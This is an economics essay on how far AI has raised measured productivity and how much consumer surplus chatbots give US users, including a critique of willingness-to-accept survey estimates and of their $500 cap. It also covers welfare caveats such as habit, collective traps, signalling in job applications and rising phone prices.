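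Only 1.8% of employees work in the sector, but its effect on the national figure is larger than that suggests. The St. Louis Fed's data imply that in early 2024 its workers each produced about four times as much as the average worker, which puts its share of output at roughly 7%. Its contribution to national growth was therefore about:

0.07 × 13.7% ≈ 1 percentage point

That is nearly half of the national increase. If AI caused all of the sector's growth above its usual rate, it added about 0.4 points. Both numbers are probably too high because the calculation uses constant prices, which give too much weight to products that have become cheaper, as the 1982 prices did for computers.

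Even 0.4 points would matter, but much of it could come from selling AI services rather than using them. A data centre full of expensive chips has very high output per worker simply because it employs few people. Counting the chips as capital would lower the gain in total factor productivity, perhaps by a lot.

In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Baumol described this pattern of rapid growth in a small sector alongside slow growth in others. But slow adoption would produce the same pattern at this stage, because the industries closest to a new technology usually adopt it first.

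Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found a similar contrast, with no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. If those uses made up 2% of all costs, a 30% gain in them would raise national output by only 0.6%. Small national gains are therefore consistent with large gains in trials, but they do not show whether AI could help much with the other 98% of costs once firms reorganise.

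Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for a link between AI and productivity across industries. They estimated AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no separate line for it. In their main model, AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs that industries needed. The results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. AI is so new that changing the start date can change which years count as evidence.

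### What executives report

In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in 2026, more than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. This result is as consistent with bottlenecks as with delay, because executives would give the same answer whether their firms had barely begun to use AI or used it only for tasks that had not been limiting output.

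How firms use AI is more informative. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at typical US firms, found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". A February publication from the Federal Reserve (2026) cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and adds that some had given up. Firms that have not yet changed how they work cannot have received the full benefit, so these findings support the view that the gains are delayed. But pilots may also be going no further because AI is of little use to most firms.

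The executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Many firms may still be learning to turn saved time into sales, or the executives may have been too optimistic, as the software developers in METR's first trial were.

The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from lower costs. Simple bottleneck arithmetic does not cover gains of this kind, because it includes only the effect of making existing tasks cheaper. A firm that uses AI to design a product its customers prefer may gain a great deal without automating much of its work, though part of that gain may come at a competitor's expense.

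Companies also mention AI more often when they explain productivity improvements to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have an incentive to do this while investors are enthusiastic about AI. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while national output and employment show few signs of a broad transformation.

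### How easily AI replaces other inputs

What happens to the amount that firms spend on AI as it gets cheaper is a more direct test. Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI for every $90 it spends on labour, and the price of AI halves. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it uses about 1.4 times as much AI per worker, and its spending on AI falls to about $7 for every $90 of labour. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much AI per worker and spends $20. The relation that Bontadini and colleagues use is:

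ln(AI's income share ÷ labour's share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ price of AI)

If AI's share rises as its price falls, it is replacing labour. If its share falls, the two are complements, and the people who work with AI limit the gain.

The elasticity is difficult to estimate from real data. National accounts record too little AI capital in the industries that use it, so the estimate comes out too low. A few AI developers also account for much of the investment, so an economy-wide estimate may mainly describe how those companies build AI. And firms may respond slowly to lower prices while they reorganise.

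Bontadini and colleagues therefore also estimate how demand for each input responds to the prices of several others. The inputs include a rough measure of organisational capital, which is the value of a firm's procedures, management methods and supplier relationships. Taken alone, their price index for AI would suggest that AI use is about to spread very widely. Their estimates of substitution between inputs and their simulations are less clear-cut, and are consistent with an economy where firms have invested too little in reorganisation and weak links hold back output.

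Those explanations lead to different forecasts. If firms have invested too little in reorganisation, they can make up for it later, so the gains would only be delayed. But that investment would not remove a task that only people can do. Even a reliable estimate of the elasticity would not settle how much output will grow. Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI could replace a lot of labour and still add little to output if firms use it mostly for tasks that were not limiting them. For example, a company could automate all its internal newsletters without increasing its sales.

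Firms that already use AI heavily offer the best evidence on whether delay or bottlenecks explain the productivity record. Gains that keep growing for years, as they did with earlier computers, would point to delay. If bottlenecks are the cause, these firms' gains should level off while AI keeps getting cheaper, and more of their budget should go to people who do the work AI can't do. If AI starts to do that work too, compute should take a growing share of their costs even as its price falls.

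## What free digital goods are worth to their users

Productivity figures leave out most of what people get from AI outside work, especially from free chatbots. Economists have tried to put a money value on such benefits since the early years of the internet. Their latest estimate for AI chatbots in the United States is $183 billion a year, far more than people pay for them. But estimates like this depend heavily on the answers of about one user in eight.

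### Why GDP records so little

GDP values each good at its price, so a free good adds nothing, however much people use it. The money that pays for free services enters GDP only indirectly. If a shoe company spends $1 million on Facebook advertisements, statisticians treat that spending as a cost of selling shoes. Advertising revenue would also be a poor measure of the benefit to users, because advertisers pay for how many people see an advertisement, not for how much those people value the page it appears on.

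Free goods can reduce GDP. A household that used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone might now buy only a $300 phone that takes pictures. Unless statisticians adjust the phone's price for its camera, measured output falls by $200, even though the household can do everything it could before and has $200 more to spend. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) cites estimates that people took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of a photo fell from 50 cents to nothing.

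The value of one more use does not measure what a free service is worth to its users, because people use the service until another search or message is worth nothing to them. A statistic that values every use the same as the last one therefore gives zero, even if people would be much worse off without the service.

### Valuing the time people spend

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow argued in 2006 that people use the internet mainly at the expense of their time, not their money. In their data for 2005, the internet's share of people's time was about 30 times its share of their spending. A person who spends an hour online gives up the wage they could have earned, so Goolsbee and Klenow used the wage as the price of an hour online and estimated a demand curve. The benefit to users is the area below the demand curve and above the price.

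Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, describes a study which found that the benefit to users could be as much as 3% of "full income", which is money income plus the value of leisure time. For the median person in the study's data, the benefit was about $3,000 a year.

The result depends on what an hour of leisure is worth. A retired person, for example, gives up no wages by spending a day online. Time spent is also a poor measure of the value of tools that save time. If a chatbot answers in one minute a question that used to take twenty minutes of searching, the user spends less time online, and an estimate based on hours could count the improvement as a loss.

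### Asking what people would accept

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) used online experiments to measure what economists call willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Each participant accepted or refused a single offer, such as $50 to go without Facebook for a month, and the amount varied at random between participants. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the amount that half would accept is the median value.

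Wladawsky-Berger (2019) lists the median values for eight kinds of service in 2017:

| Service | Payment needed to give it up for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

Few people could have paid $17,530 a year to keep using search engines. The eight figures total about $32,000, roughly three-quarters of US disposable income per person at the time, but the values of separate services cannot strictly be added because some services replace or depend on others. The offers were also hypothetical. Brynjolfsson later presented a preliminary estimate of $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, for 24 categories of digital goods. This is only a third of the earlier sum for eight categories, so such totals are very rough.

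With Facebook, the researchers could attach real consequences to the choice. They told participants that they would carry out the decision of one person in every 200 and could check remotely whether that person stayed off Facebook. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports a median value of $42.17 a month among 2,885 users in 2016 and 2017, with a 95% confidence interval from $32.53 to $54.47. More than a fifth of users valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month.

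### Adding free goods to GDP

GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits, extends GDP to include such values. The simpler version is:

GDP-B = GDP + the extra income people would need to be equally well off without the free goods

GDP-B growth is the growth in this total after removing inflation. Facebook was worth $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, to the median user. Multiplying $506 by 202 million US users gives $102 billion, which raises the total for 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the whole $102 billion counts as growth since then. Including it raises growth over the 14 years from 28.82% to 29.50%.

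The second version treats a new good as one whose price has fallen from a level so high that nobody would have bought it. This is closer to the economic theory of new goods, but nobody has observed that price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it at $2,152 a year by drawing a straight line through the answers and leaving out the lowest and highest offers. Other assumptions give quite different growth rates:

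| Measure | Average annual growth, 2003–17 |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | 1.83% |
| GDP-B, simpler version | 1.87% |
| GDP-B, starting price of $780 | 1.84% |
| GDP-B, starting price of $2,152 | 1.91% |
| GDP-B, starting price of $8,126 | 2.20% |

Including all the offers in the line gives the highest price. The researchers prefer the estimates of 1.87% and 1.91%, and describe Facebook's contribution as 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. The upper figure is slightly larger than the table suggests because they divide the total difference by 14 instead of compounding it. Facebook's contribution is large for one product, but small compared with the swings in US growth since the 1990s.

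### Whether free goods explain the slowdown after 2004

Growth in US output per hour fell by more than half after 2004, as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that growth had not really slowed and that statisticians were missing the benefits of the new services. Syverson calculated that without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person.

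As with the slowdown after 1973, uncounted benefits could explain the gap only if they had grown since 2004 by about as much as the gap itself. Syverson tested this explanation in four ways and found problems each time.

Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data. The slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or where technology industries made up more of the economy. It should have been larger there if it reflected errors in measuring the benefits of these technologies.

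Estimates of the internet's value were also too small to fill the gap. Most of those Syverson reviewed were below $150 billion a year. Syverson got the largest by applying Goolsbee and Klenow's figure of 3% of full income to 2015, using generous assumptions. Full income was $128,400 per person, made up of $42,100 in disposable income and 10.8 hours of leisure a day valued at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. This made the internet worth about $3,850 per person, or $990 billion in total for people with broadband at home. The total had grown by $842 billion since 2004, which would fill less than a third of the gap. All of the growth came from more people getting broadband, because the value per user was the same in both years.

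For the third test, Syverson looked at the industries that make computers, software, media and communications. If they had produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their real output would have grown nearly fivefold between 2004 and 2015, instead of the 64% in official figures.

The last test used the rule that a country's total income should equal its total output. If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, measured income would exceed measured output. Income did exceed output, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of a productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages.

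Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, reached the same answer by correcting the official data. They found many errors but no evidence that the errors had grown. Better price indexes for computers and communications equipment raised estimated growth more before 2004 than afterwards, because the United States made more of that equipment in the earlier period. The corrected data therefore showed a slightly worse slowdown in output per hour. Growth had also slowed in retail and wholesale trade, where output is relatively easy to measure.

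They also questioned whether free services belong in productivity figures at all. A parent who plays football with a child combines a bought ball with an hour of free time. Watching free videos is similar, and enjoying them more does not make companies more productive. By one estimate, free services brought gains of about $25 billion a year between 2002 and 2011. Counting those gains would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in business output, compared with a slowdown of more than 1.75 points.

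This is strong evidence that free goods do not explain the slowdown, but it does not show that they are worth little. Although $842 billion is too small to fill the gap, it comes to about $2,600 a year for every American.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used the same kind of experiment for AI. They surveyed US adults who had used generative AI, and kept 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for a month starting the next morning in exchange for a randomly chosen amount: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

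They then fitted a curve to the answers. It is equivalent to:

share who refuse = 1 ÷ (1 + (offer ÷ median)^slope)

A curve plots the share of users who refuse to give up AI for a month against the payment offered. Half refuse an offer equal to the median, and the slope determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve from $0 to $500 is the mean monthly value per user. For example, someone who values AI at $50 a month refuses every offer below $50, and so adds $50 to the sum that is divided by the number of users. Multiplying the mean by the number of US users and by 12 gives the total annual surplus.

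Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, reports an earlier survey of 2,000 users, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds results for July 2026:

| | End of 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 | slightly lower |
| Median value per user, per month | about $3 | $3.39 | $11.48 | – |
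| US users | 82 million | 99 million | 115 million | more than 122 million (implied) |
| Total surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The 2026 paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in its abstract and results table, but as $2.27 in parts of the text.

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the total rose by $56 billion. Higher value per user accounts for about $31 billion of this, more users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for the rest. Over the next four months the value per user fell slightly, so the growth came entirely from new users.

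How often people used AI was the best predictor of its value to them. The median value was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users. A college degree made no clear difference, and neither did the choice of chatbot.

Users seem to get much more value from chatbots than they pay for. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compares the 2024 surplus of $97 billion with that year's US revenue of about $7 billion at four leading companies. The 2026 paper compares a surplus of $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier technologies, citing Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators kept around 3% of the gains to society from major advances in the late twentieth century.

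The two comparisons are not equivalent, though. Nordhaus estimated innovators' profits, whereas most of an AI company's revenue goes to computing and staff. The $14.2 billion also excludes sales to businesses, which make up most of Anthropic's revenue, for example.

### How the total depends on the highest offer

In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500. If that share holds for all users, about 14 million people value AI at $500 a month or more. Counting each of them at exactly $500 a month gives $83 billion a year, nearly half of the total.

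The paper does not publish the slope of its curve, but applying the formula above to the mean and median gives a slope of about 0.41. At that slope, multiplying an offer by 2.7 should raise the share who accept by about 8.5 percentage points on average, which is close to the 8.7 reported in the paper's appendix.

A curve with a slope this low has no finite mean. Refusals fall so slowly that the area under the curve keeps growing without limit as the offers rise. The mean is finite only if the slope is above one, so the published figure depends on the decision to stop at $500. Calculations with the same curve show how much the limit matters:

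| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $38.50 | $53 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $202 | $279 billion |

Doubling the limit raises the mean by 62%. This is probably an overestimate, because the curve predicts that 17% or 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did. Starting from 12% and using the same slope, doubling the limit still raises the mean by about 40%, or about $52 a month.

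Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative, which is true if everyone who refused would really want more. But some people may refuse any offer in a survey without thinking about the amount. If 5% of respondents did this, they would add $25 to the mean, a fifth of the published figure. Almost everyone passed the survey's attention checks, but a person can read a question carefully and still not take an imaginary payment seriously.

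The survey from the end of 2024 has the same weakness. In it, 27.5% of users refused $150 and 12.2% refused $400. Linear interpolation between the published shares gives a mean of about $98, which matches the reported mean, and about half of that comes from the range between $150 and $400.

The GDP-B paper used the median to value Facebook because the median is less sensitive to extreme answers. By the same method, AI would have been worth only $16 billion a year in March 2026. But a median is a poor basis for a total when values are this uneven, because it would be the same whether the top eighth of users valued AI at $50 a month or $5,000.

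Small changes in the answers also move the median a lot. The fitted curves imply that about 39% of users would have refused $11.48 in July 2025, compared with 50% in March 2026, and that rise of 11 percentage points more than tripled the median. A smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52 for all AI tools, while Brynjolfsson's preliminary results from around the same time put ChatGPT alone at $25.

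Converting monthly values to yearly ones adds further uncertainty. The 2026 paper suggests that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year, but in the earlier Facebook experiments, a year was worth only about ten times as much as a month. At that ratio, the total for March 2026 would be $144 billion instead of $172 billion.

### Imaginary offers, work and willingness to pay

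Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up. People often overstate values when no money is at stake, but they understated Facebook's. Collis reports that valuations were 3.5 times as high when the choice was real. Someone may accept a hypothetical $20 but reconsider when they are about to lose touch with their friends. Chatbots may be different, since users can fall back on a search engine. A test with real choices would be difficult, because researchers would have to make sure that participants avoided every AI tool for a month.

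If the bias stays the same from one survey to the next, estimates of growth in value are more reliable than estimates of its level, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue. But sampling error affects the growth estimates too. Only about 270 people saw each offer in March 2026, so the 12% who refused $500 could easily have been 8% or 16%. A small fall in value per user, like the one in July, may be due to chance.

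Almost half of the respondents used AI at work, which was associated with a median value about $9 a month higher, after allowing for other differences between users. An accountant who would struggle to meet deadlines without AI might refuse $500 to give it up, because losing a client would cost more. But part of that benefit already appears in GDP as accounting services, so adding the whole surplus to GDP would count that part twice.

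The pseudonymous blogger stevenc81 argues in *What AI is actually worth* that the published total is five to ten times too high. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only about 50 million paid for it, and stevenc81 reasons that people who valued it at $124.50 a month would pay $20. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people who can already use a free chatbot have reason to pay $20 only if the paid version is worth at least that much more to them. Someone who values the free version at $100 a month and the upgrade at $5 would not subscribe.

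A more serious problem is that people generally ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because a payment has to come out of their income and partly because they dislike losses. stevenc81 cites a 2002 review of many studies in which the ratio averaged about seven to one. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year for all users.

Willingness to accept is the compensation people would need for losing AI, and it is the usual measure for something they already have. Willingness to pay is what they would give up to keep AI, which is easier to compare with the money spent on compute. Neither number is simply the correct one, and an average ratio between them, drawn from many kinds of goods, may not fit chatbots.

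The post also reduces the estimate because people could use search engines and other websites instead. But respondents were giving up only their AI tools, so they could already take those alternatives into account. The true surplus could plausibly range from tens of billions to a few hundred billion dollars a year.

### Why value per user can stall while models improve

Total surplus grew 58% in the year to July 2026. If training compute grew fivefold that year, as it has in recent years, the elasticity of surplus with respect to compute was at most about 0.28, which assumes that better models caused all of the growth. Value per user rose by no more than 27%, which implies an elasticity of at most 0.15. Quality-adjusted AI output, by contrast, may have been growing more than twentyfold a year.

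New users can lower the average value per user even if AI becomes no less useful to anyone. Suppose 100 people each value a chatbot at $120 a month, and ten more people who each value it at $50 start using it. The total surplus rises by $500 a month, but the average falls to about $114. Late adopters probably have less use for AI on average, since people with the most to gain had more reason to start early.

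Better models also add little to many everyday uses. Greater mathematical ability, for example, is little help in choosing a restaurant. In the March 2026 survey, 84% of users looked for information and 54% got help with writing, but only 40% used AI for technical work such as programming or data analysis. Cheaper computation makes no direct difference to people who already pay nothing, unless companies use the savings to give them better models or higher usage limits.

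The survey measures how much better off people are with AI tools than without them, so its results also depend on the alternatives. If search engines and phones answer more questions, people lose less by giving up a separate chatbot. Those answers may come from the same kind of AI, but respondents may not think of a search engine or phone as an AI tool. The value they report for chatbots could then fall even as the value of AI rises.

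Finally, the $500 limit hides any gains among the people who value AI most. If better coding agents raise AI's value to a programmer from $600 to $2,000 a month, the programmer refuses every offer in both surveys, and the value is recorded as $500 each time. The measured value per user could therefore stay flat even if these users gained a great deal.

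## When willingness to pay is a poor guide to welfare

The estimate that chatbots are worth $183 billion a year to Americans assumes that the payment people want for giving up a product measures how much better off it makes them. That payment can overstate the benefit when people use a product out of habit, because everyone else does, or to gain at their rivals' expense. It may also leave out costs to other people. Money valuations can also be too low, because patients benefit from research they did not pay for, and poor people cannot offer much for things they badly need.

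### Habit

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked US Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was about $100 and the mean about $180. The researchers then paid a random group of those who would accept $102 or less to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of those willing to accept that amount. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

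Habit could explain why people wanted $100 to give up Facebook even though it made them slightly less happy. After four weeks away, they asked for up to 14% less to stay off it for another four, and they were still using it less several weeks later. But if habit had been the main reason for the original valuation, the amount they asked for should have fallen much further. People who left also knew less about the news, so Facebook had given them something that questions about happiness do not measure.

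A later study with about 35,000 people found smaller effects. According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025), emotional well-being rose by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. These gains are about 15% to 22% of what established psychological treatments usually achieve.

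Another experiment measured habit more directly. Researchers paid people to spend less time on social media, and found that they still used it less after the payments ended (Brookings, 2026). People were also willing to pay for an app the researchers offered that limits screen time, which suggests that they wanted to use social media less but could not do so without help. The researchers attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. These problems probably account for less than a third of the value, because the hours people regret are likely to be the ones they value least.

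### Giving up chatbots

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, reports a similar experiment with AI. The trial screened 7,900 US users of ChatGPT and kept 2,895 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked AI websites for a randomly chosen group and tracked whether they complied.

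Forty dollars a week is about $173 a month, well above the $124.50 the average user wanted in the March 2026 survey. So even people who value AI highly may be less lonely without it. But the trial left out anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, and those users may get the most from AI. Being lonelier also doesn't mean that a person is worse off overall. An accountant who finishes work two hours earlier with ChatGPT may reasonably accept a little less conversation with colleagues.

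The effect also depends on what the chatbot is for. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several universities in which some students received an AI tool designed to improve well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the tool, as one would expect when people settle in, but it fell significantly more steeply among those who had it. Their resilience also rose, while that of the other students stayed the same.

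Other trials are less informative. In one, the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. According to the research site Human-AI Coevolution, the version people received made no overall difference, but those who chose to use it more had worse social and psychological outcomes. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, and since everyone used a chatbot, the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

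*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with a total of 190 participants and found no statistically significant change in loneliness. The estimate was a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials cannot rule out a large effect in either direction.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, have less randomised evidence behind them than therapy chatbots, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Among those who kept using the service, heavier use had no direct association with later well-being after accounting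 for in-person time with others. Any harm from companion chatbots may therefore come mainly from replacing time with friends, in which case people with few friends to see would be harmed less.

### Products that users wish did not exist

When researchers ask what someone would accept to give up TikTok, they assume that everyone else will keep using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also asked more than 1,000 US college students what it would be worth to them if everyone taking part at their university left together. The choices could have real financial consequences. The average values for four weeks were:

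| Current users' valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when other students have also received an offer to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Having everyone leave, including themselves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A standard survey would report only the first row and conclude that TikTok makes its users better off. The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had it. Both can be true because being the only person without TikTok is worse than living where nobody uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, express the relationship in a formula equivalent to:

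value compared with leaving alone = value compared with a world without the product − well-being of a non-user

A non-user's well-being is also measured against a world without the product. For TikTok, the formula gives 55 = −24 − (−79). A user who quit while others stayed would be $79 worse off than if TikTok did not exist, but one who stays is only $24 worse off. Staying is therefore sensible, even for someone with perfect self-control.

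The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants gave the mass deactivation of Instagram only about a 45% chance of happening, though those who considered it more likely valued the platform even more negatively.

Which platform looked worse depended on how the question was asked. When money was involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The experiment is good evidence that many users feel trapped, but it is not good evidence about which platform is worse.

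The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them. The negative results for social media therefore do not come simply from a dislike of technology companies or from how the researchers asked the question.

AI may create similar pressure in schools. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, normally worth $60. The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. More than a third of what parents would pay at 80% was therefore due to the increase in other teenagers' use (0.6 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.38).

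Some parents also learned about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on a test of quantitative reasoning once they lost access. This made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effects and raised the share who would prefer that no students could use it from 44% to 57%, but it hardly changed how much they would pay for it. Apparently, these parents would still pay because they feared that their own child would fall behind without AI.

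Surveys of AI's value cannot detect this problem, because they ask each person about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. The problem is probably small when people use a chatbot to understand a tax form, because they benefit just as much if other people understand it too, but it could be large when people use AI to compete for a limited number of places.

### Better letters for every applicant

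Job applications are an example of such competition. Before ChatGPT, an applicant who tailored a letter to a job showed some ability and effort. Economists call such a letter a signal, and it works only if weaker applicants find it harder to produce. Once everyone can get a tailored letter in seconds, employers learn much less from it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote cover letters. Access to the tool made letters better tailored to the job and raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, although the callback result was not robust to changes in the assumptions. Across the market, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers gave more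 weight to applicants' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the total amount of interviewing or hiring. If the tool did help its users get more callbacks, those callbacks probably came at the expense of other applicants. Established freelancers may also have benefited at the expense of newcomers, who had no reputation score.

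Suppose 50 equally good applicants compete for a project that is worth $500 to whoever gets it, and an applicant who writes the application letter with AI is twice as likely to be chosen as one who doesn't. If all 50 use AI, each still has a 2% chance. An applicant who stopped using it would have only about a 1% chance, so each would want about $5 to give it up. These amounts add up to $250, but the employer still hires one person, so as a group the applicants gain only the time they save on writing.

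The employer may also hire the wrong person. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same website to estimate that, before AI, employers valued a substantially better-tailored letter (one standard deviation above another) as much as a $26 lower bid. In their simulation of a market where letters carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

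Wages fell 5% and workers' surplus fell 4%, but the combined surplus of workers and employers fell only 1%. Workers no longer spent time on letters, and employers paid lower wages, which made up for the weaker hires. These figures come from a model that isolates the effect of letters, so they leave out any improvement in the work that freelancers do with AI.

Experiments outside the website also suggest that AI makes applicants harder to tell apart. In one reported by Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4% to 9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but they did not get more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

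AI can even make signalling more expensive without making it less accurate, as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows in a mathematical model. Suppose that looking like a strong applicant is worth $100, and that each page of a work sample costs a weak applicant $50 of effort and a strong one $20. Two pages are enough to discourage imitation, because they would cost the weak applicant the full $100, while the strong applicant spends $40.

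If AI lowers these costs to $10 and $5 a page, the strong applicant has to spend $50 on ten pages to discourage imitation. Each page takes the strong applicant a quarter of the effort it did before, but the strong applicant is worse off because AI helped the weak applicant more. The employer learns the same from ten pages as it would have learned from two before.

The opposite can happen too. Competition to impress employers already wasted effort before AI, and if letters lose all their value, people may stop writing them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) find in *AI and the Market for Signals* that the result depends on whether workers can sell AI-assisted output as well as buy it. If they can only buy it, the most able workers may work even harder to stand out. If they can also sell it and AI is abundant, effort no longer helps anyone stand out, and everyone puts too little effort into learning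 skills.

### Dearer phones and computers

Chatbot users do not consider how AI affects people who want to buy a phone. Data centres need large quantities of memory chips, which phones and computers also use. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) describes a forecast by the market research firm IDC that the average smartphone price will rise about 29% in 2026, and that shipments of phones and personal computers will each fall about 14%. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

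The average price also rises when manufacturers drop their cheapest models, so the price of a particular phone may rise by less than 29%. But a buyer who can no longer find a cheap phone is still worse off.

Much of the extra money that buyers pay is a transfer rather than a loss to society as a whole. Suppose a memory shortage raises the price of a phone from $150 to $190. Someone who still buys it loses $40, but memory makers gain most of that. Someone who would have paid up to $170 goes without and loses $20 of surplus, which nobody else receives. Higher prices also encourage companies to build more memory factories, so part of the cost may be temporary. An estimate of AI's benefit based on chatbot users' valuations includes none of these losses.

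### Benefits to people who never use AI

Such an estimate also leaves out gains to other people. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on AI and discovers a cheap drug that gives 100,000 patients an extra year of healthy life. If each year is worth $50,000, the benefit is $5 billion. The AI company receives $1 million, and a survey of chatbot users would miss the benefit, since many patients may never have used a chatbot or heard that AI played a part. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a few percent of the gains from innovation suggests large benefits to other people are normal.

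Some medical uses of AI don't help people who don't use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. If doctors had learned from patients who arrived better prepared, their other patients should have benefited. The researchers found no such effect, and the differences between doctors who had seen chatbot users and other doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended. A new drug is different because doctors can prescribe it to any patient, no matter who discovered it.

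### A dollar to the rich and a dollar to the poor

Even a valuation that counted everyone affected would give more weight to people with more money. Economists often describe the benefit people get from income, which they call utility, with a logarithm:

utility = ln(income)

With this formula, an extra dollar adds 1 ÷ income to utility, so it is worth 50 times as much to someone who lives on $2,000 a year as to someone who lives on $100,000. But a given percentage increase in income adds the same amount to anyone's utility.

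Suppose an AI medical adviser would raise the utility of either person by 0.05, about as much as 5% more income would. The most that each would pay is:

income × (1 − e^−0.05)

The person with $2,000 would pay up to about $98 for the same benefit that the person with $100,000 would pay up to about $4,877 for. An analyst who only added up willingness to pay would therefore choose to help one person with $100,000 over 49 people with $2,000 each.

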